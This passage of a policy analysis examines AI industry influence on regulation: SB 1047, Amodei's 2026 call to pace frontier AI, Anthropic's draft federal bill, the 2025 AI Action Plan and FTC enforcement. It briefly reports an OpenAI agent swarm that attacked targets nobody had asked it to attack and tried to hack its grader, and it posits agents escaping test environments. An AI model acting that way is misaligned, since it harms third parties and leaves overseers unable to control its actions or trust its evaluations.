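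The argument has another problem when applied to frontier models. A company that wants to compete with the leaders may need to spend a billion dollars or more on chips and training. Spending $10 million on compliance would add 1 percent or less to that. Compliance costs might matter a great deal to a company building a medical chatbot, but a law that covers only frontier models wouldn't apply to that company.

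Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, although it covered only the largest developers. This is also evidence against the theory that strict rules protect incumbents, which would predict that all three would welcome the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is easier to reconcile with the theory because it invests in start-ups. So is Meta's, because a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them if a law later requires it to withdraw the model. Google's opposition is harder to explain because it is a well-established company. Either these companies misjudged their own interests or, as seems much more likely, they expected the rules to cost them more than they would gain from the burden on their rivals.

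The incumbent-advantage argument could still be right, because rules can protect leading companies without raising anyone's compliance costs. A licensing agency could refuse licenses to newcomers. A ban on open weights would remove cheap competitors. A law that let the leading companies agree on how fast to improve their products might save them a lot of the money they spend competing with each other.

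### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

The last of these possibilities became a public fight in September 2026. Days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

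Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, whatever their motives.

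Several rivals responded warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted "Dario is right" and that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial, also counted people at Google DeepMind among the supporters. Most of these responses stopped short of backing the plan. Altman's remark to his staff, for example, was about what OpenAI might do itself and did not ask for a legal limit.

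David Sacks rejected the idea. He had by then left his post as the White House's AI "czar", though CBS News still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that companies that want to slow down can simply do so (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also opposed a system of government approvals and preferred to discipline developers through product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Constantin points out that the EU has its own strict product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December. Sacks also called the fears a panic that served major companies politically, and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political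 ploy for major players*). The resignation and the essay came within days of each other, but timing alone is weak evidence that they were coordinated.

Sacks's first objection holds for the first of Amodei's steps, which Anthropic took without anyone's permission, but it is weaker against the second. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't, while the technology still arrives at nearly the same time. Every company could therefore prefer that all of them slow down and still have good reason not to do so alone. Liability helps with harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for. It does nothing for people who have died, and it works less well when the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the company's assets.

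The antitrust objection is stronger. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". The companies could share safety research without agreeing on speed, and Congress could set a speed limit itself after hearing from people who don't own shares in the companies. An exemption that let the leading companies negotiate the limit among themselves would be much harder to defend.

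Anthropic has since made sacrifices that nobody forced on it, which is some evidence that Amodei was sincere. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But these sacrifices may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, which Amodei opposes.

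Most of the evidence for self-interest concerns Anthropic's position at the time. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei even promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

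Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on its design. Holding every company to the same limited rate of improvement would keep the leader ahead, while limiting only the most advanced models would make the leader wait as the others caught up. Musk's enthusiasm makes more sense under the second design, since xAI was not in the lead. Amodei's September essay describes limits on the rate of progress, which sounds closer to the first design, but the phrase is general enough that it could lead to either kind of law.

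Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to leaving him in charge. That seems right, because sincere people often misjudge how much their own interests shape their views. A company can believe its own warnings and still prefer the remedy that burdens it least, so it is better judged by the specific rules it proposes in writing.

### The bill that Anthropic took to Congress

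On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The main alternative, the FRONTIER Act, was already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced it in July. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of what Mythos could do.

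According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

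The evaluators would need no licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that they could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payment by results would not prevent this, because an evaluator whose fee is guaranteed this year still knows that the developer can hire someone more agreeable next year.

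To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The disaster that Amodei described in September was 6 to 12 months away, and a regulator who shared his forecast and wanted to act early would have trouble showing that the risk was "imminent."

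Commerce also could not block anything itself. It would have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case in addition to the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it contained no instruction for the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

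Anthropic's draft would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but leave child safety laws and some others in place. The FRONTIER Act does much the same. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is under existing law.

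The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that preempts state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". This may be the most serious objection, since Anthropic itself argues for legislation on the grounds that AI is changing faster than anyone can plan for.

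Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. A company that wanted no regulation is unlikely to have volunteered them. The developer seems willing to accept duties to test and report, but not to let an official act quickly on the results.

Anthropic had some reason to be wary. Earlier in 2026 the administration sent it an export-control directive that led it to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone, and it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. After that, even a company that was completely sincere about safety might want the Commerce Department to need a judge's approval before blocking a model. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, agrees that officials could abuse the power to block models, or the threat of it. But he thinks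 that they already use that power ad hoc, and that a formal procedure should let them block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

Cimino conceded some of the criticism in his reply. He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language because policymakers had asked for that. It left out newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

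He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, though he accepted that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm. He also objected to the draft bill as an opening offer. A company that circulates a draft bill shows legislators what it would accept, and they may see little reason to demand more than the developer best known for safety has asked for.

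By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more in public. *Part 2* outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the speed limit on itself. If the next draft Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress includes these limits and an agency able to enforce them, the October draft will look like an early compromise that later events made outdated. If it doesn't, legislators will have good reason to trust the October draft over the essays as a guide to what the company wants.

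## How closely does the US AI Action Plan follow what companies asked for?

Companies' requests are easiest to compare with the result when a government invites written proposals and then publishes a policy, as the Trump administration did in 2025 for the US national AI strategy.

### How the administration wrote the Plan

President Trump signed an order on AI on 23 January 2025. The order gave his science and national security advisers 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan", according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information, a public call for written views, and accepted responses until 15 March. The request suggested topics, including data centres, chips and open-source development. OSTP received 8,755 comments, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported.

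AI companies were a small minority of those who commented on the plan. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association that also sent a comment, found submissions from bankers, a newspaper chain and civil-liberties groups. Garcia (2025) wrote for Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns against monopolies in digital markets. More than 400 people from Hollywood signed a letter about copyright.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It has 28 pages and more than 90 recommended actions, and its main drafter was Dean Ball, then an OSTP adviser, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Three officials signed it, including David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. A technology forum and the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, hosted the launch event. The Plan is nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*,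 so most of it depended on agencies to act later. Trump signed three related orders the same day, on data centre permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI" in government purchasing.

Written comments were only one way to reach the drafters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. OpenAI's submission and at least one think tank's include the same statement that the government may reuse their contents "without attribution", so officials could have copied a company's paragraph into the Plan without saying where it came from.

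### Six requests compared with the text

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Georgetown University student Dinesh compared the Plan with submissions from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. He concluded that AI companies "successfully advocated for several advantageous provisions". His study helps locate the matches, but several of them look different when compared with the original documents. The table compares requests in six areas with the full text of the Plan, available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

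| Subject | What companies asked for | What the Plan contains | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google and Amazon wanted federal law to override them | Agencies should weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds, and may limit the money | Partial |
| Federal testing | OpenAI wanted voluntary testing through one federal office; Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model for national security | Testing for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Close |
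| Open-weight models | Meta wanted federal support for them and no export controls on them | Federal support, with the choice to release left to the developer; nothing about exempting them from export controls | Close, except on exports |
| Environmental permits | OpenAI wanted exclusions from environmental review; Meta wanted a nationwide water permit for data centres | New exclusions, and an instruction to explore a nationwide water permit | Close |
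| Copyright | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted AI training to count as fair use | Nothing | None |
| Export controls | OpenAI and Google wanted fewer limits on sales to friendly countries; Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips | Stricter enforcement, new controls on parts for chipmaking, and help for AI exports | Mixed |

Under the Plan's funding provision, a state can lose some federal AI money but keeps its law, so Dinesh goes too far in writing that the provision is "functionally enacting federal preemption". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its submission (Lehane, 2025) that preemption would take an act of Congress, so OSTP had no power to grant the company's request for preemption. The Plan also says that states may pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Later federal action against state laws went further than the Plan.

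OpenAI had offered voluntary testing in return for "liability protections including preemption", as Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025). The Plan includes the voluntary testing but not the protection from liability, so OpenAI got only a weak version of what it had asked for.

The Plan matches companies' requests on testing more closely than Dinesh realized. He links Anthropic's call for national security testing to a provision on evaluating Chinese models, but his quotation omits the words showing that the provision is about whether the models repeat Communist Party talking points. Lehane had asked the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". A provision near the end of the Plan matches this better, calling for assessments led by the federal testing body CAISI of "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors".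 Anthropic said after the launch that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, though companies have reasons to say so whether or not officials used their ideas.

Meta may well have helped win the Plan's support for open-weight models, but it wasn't the only group asking for it. Dinesh attributes the support largely to Meta because "no other top AI company even discussed this issue", but Lehane did discuss it. He called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted open models to be readily available to developers abroad. Hugging Face (2025), whose business is hosting shared models, also commented. Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* pointed out that the government had listed open source among its topics. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that Meta helped to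 found, wanted a permanent national computing resource for researchers, and the Plan takes a step towards one. Meta didn't get everything it wanted. It warned in its submission that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race with China, but the Plan doesn't promise to avoid them.

The companies' clearest failure was on copyright, which Dinesh's case study leaves out. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lacked fair use (the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission), the AI race would be "effectively over". Meta wanted the president to settle the question by executive order, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The Hollywood letter and two newspaper groups opposed them. The Plan doesn't mention copyright, which left the matter with the courts, so the companies' opponents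 didn't win either. But a study that counts only the subjects the Plan took a position on makes the companies look more successful than they were.

### Did companies lose on export controls?

Dinesh's main counterexample is export controls. By his account, Google, OpenAI and Meta argued against stricter controls, but the administration put national security first. His account roughly matches the plan's text. The White House wanted to explore using location features in advanced chips to check that they weren't in "countries of concern". It also wanted to work more closely with intelligence agencies on smuggling and to introduce new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

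The companies hadn't opposed all of this. Lehane objected mainly to how many countries faced limits. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" had sorted countries into three tiers, and he wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and remove national caps on computing power. He wanted to keep strict controls on China and suggested that the government could extend them to more kinds of chips. He also favoured hardware with built-in protections against smuggling. Google and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted "balanced" controls but also more resources for the agency that enforces them, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. A company that sells to Europe or India loses nothing when officials catch someone smuggling chips into China, and it may benefit from that enforcement if the alternative is a broader ban.

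Anthropic, by contrast, asked for tighter chip controls in its submission, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. The Plan included some of the enforcement Anthropic wanted, but no clear commitment to keep the best chips from China. After the Plan came out, Anthropic still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

Google and OpenAI also won a change outside the Plan when the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two months before the Plan, that it would rescind the diffusion rule. The Plan then added a programme to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, which fits Lehane's advice that export policy should promote American AI abroad as well as restrict it. The companies disagreed with each other about export controls and each got part of what it asked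 for, so this is a poor example of industry losing.

### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

Dinesh says the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence". His legal reason is that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make rules, requires them to consider relevant comments. But that duty applies when an agency proposes a binding rule and invites comments on it. OSTP was collecting ideas for a nonbinding plan, so the Act didn't require it to consider or answer any of them.

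Even where the duty applies, an agency can consider a comment without following it, so knowing that an agency read a company's comment is little help in judging whether the comment worked. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited public comments, they made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of cases. They often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while still doing what they prefer. Other research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's figures are consistent with that finding, since about a third of the citations came with a change.

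A bigger weakness in Dinesh's method is that he compares the Plan only with what companies wanted. With 8,755 comments to choose from, almost any sensible action in the Plan will resemble something that somebody proposed. A fairer test would also look at commenters who don't build AI models. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that works on innovation policy, sent 14 pages of proposals in six areas. The Plan follows them at least partly in five:

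- **Data centres:** The institute suggested that agencies adopt one another's exclusions from environmental review and build on federal land. The Plan includes both.
- **Open models:** It wanted support for American open-source AI and a larger role for the national computing resource. The Plan supports both in general terms, without the institute's prize competitions.
- **Research:** It wanted an ambitious programme to understand how AI models work inside. The Plan has one, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.
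- **Testing:** It wanted the federal AI testing body to concentrate on national security, which is CAISI's main task in the Plan.
- **Export controls:** It recommended chips that can report their location, to hinder smuggling. The Plan has officials explore the idea.

The exception is immigration, where the think tank wanted easier visas for AI researchers and the Plan includes no such measure. OpenAI's submission covered five areas, and the company got at least part of what it wanted in all but copyright. By this rough count, the Plan follows the think tank about as closely as it follows OpenAI. The think tank's suggestion on exclusions is closer to the final wording than OpenAI's, which mentioned them as one possible feature of special "AI Economic Zones".

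This doesn't prove that the think tank had more influence than OpenAI. Both may have been telling officials what they already believed, and OpenAI had other ways to make its case. It also doesn't show that the policies are good, since a think tank can be wrong for the same reasons as a company. But anyone who treats the matches between OpenAI's proposals and the plan as proof of industry influence has to explain why the think tank's matches don't prove that it had influence too.

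Similar wording can mislead too, because it doesn't always come from copying. Lehane wanted training for "HVAC technicians, and electricians", and the Plan's section on training mentions "electricians, advanced HVAC technicians" (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). Large data centres all need a lot of wiring and cooling, so any official writing about who builds them would list the same trades.

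### The administration's own reasons

Trump and his officials had made their direction clear before the companies commented. The president rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and three days later he issued his own, called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. Platformer reviewed the submissions in March and observed that officials had already made quite clear which actions they would support. The White House says that by July it had changed the environmental review regulations of almost every relevant agency.

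Some of the Plan clearly came from the administration's politics. The Plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guide to managing AI risks. It also recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". Lehane asked for neither, and the second adds a condition for companies like his to sell language models to the government.

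The companies also tailored their submissions to the administration. Lehane's submission opens by quoting Trump's order and then Vance's speech. Platformer noted that Anthropic, which usually talks about safety, presented the risks of AI as a national security problem. A company that works out what officials want and asks for it will look influential when the policy appears, even if its submission had no effect.

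However, the comments arrived in March, when Sacks was already in the White House and technology investors had spent months with the incoming team. If industry shaped the administration's views on AI, it probably did much of that earlier. A comparison that starts with the request for information would miss any earlier influence, so it may understate industry influence as easily as overstate it.

Competition with China explains part of the rest. The White House calls AI a race that the United States must win, as it won the space race, and someone who believes that will want data centres built quickly and chips kept from China regardless of what companies say. But companies had promoted the same argument. According to Platformer, OpenAI and Meta used the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek became well known. The argument didn't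 always persuade the White House, which ignored OpenAI's request on copyright even though it came with the company's strongest warning about China.

### The water permit

Meta's request for a nationwide permit for data centres is harder to explain by ideology or by China. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit for construction that fills in or disturbs protected streams and wetlands. An individual permit can add a couple of years to a project, according to a PBS report on the industry's lobbying. For some kinds of work, the Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the programme, instead issues a nationwide permit that covers any project meeting its conditions. PBS reported that Meta and an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, specifically asked for data centres to be added to the list.

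The Plan proposes to "explore the need" for a nationwide permit under Section 404. (Dinesh counts this as two matches for Meta, a nationwide permit and a faster Section 404 process, but they are the same provision.) If the government adopts one, the Plan adds, it should require no notice to the Corps before construction and should cover sites as large as a modern AI data centre. An official who believes in deregulation would want faster permits, but that belief wouldn't by itself suggest these details, which matter to people who build data centres.

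The timing is consistent with influence by Meta but doesn't prove it. Meta commented in March, and the Corps published its proposal for the next round of nationwide permits on 18 June, five weeks before the Plan. The Plan's drafters could therefore have got the idea from the Corps, which could have got it from Meta, the Data Center Coalition or its own staff, who had to renew the programme anyway. Schiff (2025), a Democratic senator from California, wrote to the Corps about the proposal and about Trump's order of 23 July, which had the Army review whether data centres needed their own permit.

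This request also led to action in January 2026, when the Corps made data centres eligible for the streamlined permits (Willson (2026), *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*). By May, lobbyists for data centres and mining companies were pressing for wider use of the permits (Willson (2026), *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*).

The permit is the best candidate for capture in the Plan because there is a legal standard to judge it by. Nationwide permits are for activities with "no more than minimal individual and cumulative adverse environmental effects", as quoted in Schiff's letter. Carpenter suggested using statutes like this one to measure the public interest. If large data centres do more than minimal harm to wetlands, a permit that covers them departs from that standard in the direction that Meta and its trade association requested.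 If the harm is minimal, the companies got rid of a delay that protected nobody. Comparing documents can't settle which is true, because that depends on what happens at the building sites.

The industry kept its access to environmental officials after the Plan was released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a round table with the Data Center Coalition in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*. In June, EPA head Lee Zeldin announced that the agency would not pursue nationwide environmental requirements or recommendations aimed at the AI industry.

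### What the White House left out

Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the Plan "a billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech" and announced an alternative, the "People's AI Action Plan", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies for the group, warned that faster permits would undermine environmental assessments and local communities' role in them.

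The dollar figure is rhetoric, since the Plan has no budget, but the critics have a point about whose proposals are missing. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted standards for harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The White House did not take up that proposal, or one from the Center for AI Policy, which worries about catastrophes, for a law aimed at the largest models.

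The Plan doesn't include the transparency requirements for AI developers that some companies wanted. IBM told the White House that any AI law should make companies disclose when they use AI and how they trained it, according to IAPP. Anthropic said after the launch that it still wanted standards for transparency in AI development. Under the Plan, officials are to look for federal rules that hinder AI and review Federal Trade Commission cases begun under Biden. The Plan was much more likely to include proposals to remove burdens on AI developers than proposals to add them, whoever made them.

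This pattern fits Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture, but voters should also have expected it from a president who campaigned against Biden's AI rules. Because voters had some say, the Plan as a whole is a weak case for capture. A better way to prove capture would be to trace a single provision, such as the water permit, to its source through drafts, emails and meeting records.

### What companies offer as evidence

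The text of a policy may not settle how much companies influenced it, but their comments show what information they gave officials. Tran and colleagues studied comments on 40 federal requests and proposals on AI from ten agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read, which left 2,664. They then used language models to identify every source each comment cited, after checking the method against comments they had labelled by hand.

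Businesses cited sources less than every other group except individuals. For comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for academic research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest this is because companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

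The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health debates, but they found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses, so any distortion that repeated self-citation causes in what regulators read would come only partly from companies.

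These results count against one version of information capture, Wagner's account of an industry that overwhelms an agency with technical material, but they don't rule it out. The study compared comments at equal length, which removes the advantage of a company that writes more. It also excluded extra attachments, where a company would put a long technical report. Many businesses in the sample don't develop AI models, so frontier developers may behave differently. The study also didn't measure whether any comment changed a policy.

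The other version of information capture, in which regulators depend on companies for facts, fits the results better. A company describing its own systems doesn't need to cite anyone, and often nobody else could confirm the description. For example, Lehane told the White House in his submission that OpenAI trains its models not to replicate the works they learn from. This claim is central to the company's case that training is fair use, but he gave no source for it, and an official who wanted to check it would have had to ask OpenAI.

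## Has industry-friendly policy reduced federal enforcement?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, so federal action against a developer usually has to rely on older, general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, enforces the broadest of them. To protect AI innovation, the AI Action Plan called for a review of how the agency had used its powers.

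### What the FTC can do to an AI developer

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A developer deceives people if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices, such as how accurate a model is or what happens to their data. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

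Section 5 works better against false promises and ordinary harms than against the catastrophes that Amodei warns about. Suppose a developer advertises that its AI agents never leave their test environment, while its own records describe several escapes. The FTC could bring a deception case even if the escapes did no damage. If an escaped agent had emptied people's bank accounts, the agency could argue unfairness too. But a developer that openly says its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster has deceived nobody, and few judges would call that chance "likely", however large the loss.

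The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which, like subpoenas, compel a company to hand over documents and send executives to testify. This partly solves the circular problem Kwon and Casper described, in which regulators need information they have no power to demand. The agency can then sue in federal court, bring a case before its own administrative judge, or negotiate a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years.

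The FTC can't license developers or require its approval before a release. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules and statutes. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty in 2025, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, but that penalty was possible because a separate statute covers online subscriptions. In 2021, the Supreme Court removed the agency's main route to winning refunds for consumers. A first case against a frontier developer would therefore matter mostly for the conditions it imposed and the fines that would follow if the developer broke them.

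### The review clause and who stood to gain

The Action Plan calls for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden to ensure that none relies on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls for a review of all the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, under any president, and for changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation", though the White House didn't define "unduly".

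Presidents had traditionally avoided instructing the FTC because Congress set it up to be independent. Biden's order on AI only encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, as the agency saw fit, to ensure fair competition in AI and protect consumers and workers. IAPP said that appearing to directly order the agency to do something had been "taboo" until then, and noted that the clause doesn't specify who should carry out the review.

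Microsoft most clearly stood to benefit. The FTC had an open antitrust investigation into the company and had requested documents about its data centres, software licensing and AI operations, including its relationship with OpenAI. John Lopatka, an antitrust professor at Penn State, thought the clause was "bound to benefit Microsoft", according to Insurance Journal. Meta and Amazon, both fighting FTC lawsuits, had already argued that the agency's actions could hinder AI innovation. The FTC had also sent inquiries to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet about their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two developers had an indirect interest in more lenient FTC enforcement. IAPP pointed out that every big technology company is under an FTC consent decree and could now ask for a review.

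The companies that stood to gain from the clause did not necessarily ask for it, and the largest ones didn't obviously get what it seemed to offer. Amazon's settlement came about two months after the Plan, and in April 2026 the FTC still listed Meta and Amazon among the companies it was suing. The effect of the clause's first half, on investigations, is harder to judge. The FTC can drop an investigation without announcing it, so the public may never learn whether any company benefited.

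### How the FTC undid the Rytr order

The clause has had one clear result, in a case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC published its complaint on 25 September 2024 as part of a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply. Rytr's software could write customer reviews, among other things. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC alleged that these reviews often contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed. It also alleged that subscribers could generate unlimited reviews and that some had produced hundreds or even thousands.

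The agency alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that selling such a service was itself unfair because it had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned the company for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials but did not restrict the rest of its writing assistant.

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented when the FTC published the complaint and again when the outgoing majority approved the final order on 16 December 2024. Ferguson argued that the complaint's theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since someone could use any of those products to create a false advertisement. Trump later made him chairman. On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners named on the decision, set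 aside the whole order.

They gave a legal reason and a policy reason in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The legal reason was that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. Courts and the agency had accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory in at least three situations, and the commissioners went through them in turn:

- **A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.** The FTC had alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used its tool to make such material.
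- **The product is inherently deceptive.** The complaint itself acknowledged an honest use, which was to produce a first draft of a review for the customer to edit.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law.** The FTC had records of heavy use, but never alleged that Rytr knew customers were deceiving anyone, or even that they had published the reviews.

The commissioners wrote that the unfairness claim failed too, because the complaint didn't show that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to, or that any harm outweighed its benefits.

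The third point is the strongest, because a complaint about fake reviews is seriously weakened if it doesn't identify one that was published. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because Rytr's tool could invent details about a product the user had never tried, and a pencil can't. The FTC might have won with better evidence, but Rytr settled before a court ruled on the theory.

The policy reason was that the order against Rytr "unduly burdens AI innovation", contrary to Trump's January 2025 executive order and the Action Plan. This reason depends on the first. The commissioners argued that because Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody, so any burden it imposed was undue. They did not claim that the Plan allowed them to excuse a real violation.

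Ferguson had also reached his legal view ten months before the Plan was published, so he might well have reversed the order without it. But he had led an all-Republican commission since March 2025 and did not act until five months after the Plan came out. The Plan probably affected the timing of the reversal more than the outcome. None of this is evidence that a frontier developer asked for the decision.

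The FTC's reasoning would also help frontier developers, though Rytr isn't one. Google and Andreessen Horowitz had asked the government not to hold developers responsible when customers misuse their models, and the FTC has now adopted something close to that position for general-purpose tools. This protection doesn't cover a developer that has reason to know what a customer is doing, and a later commission could revive the old theory.

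Rytr also seems to be the only company whose order the FTC has set aside under the clause. DiResta (2026) reviewed the agency's AI cases for the law firm Holland & Knight in August 2026, in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, and mentioned no other order set aside this way, but did not claim that the review was complete.

### The cases the FTC kept bringing

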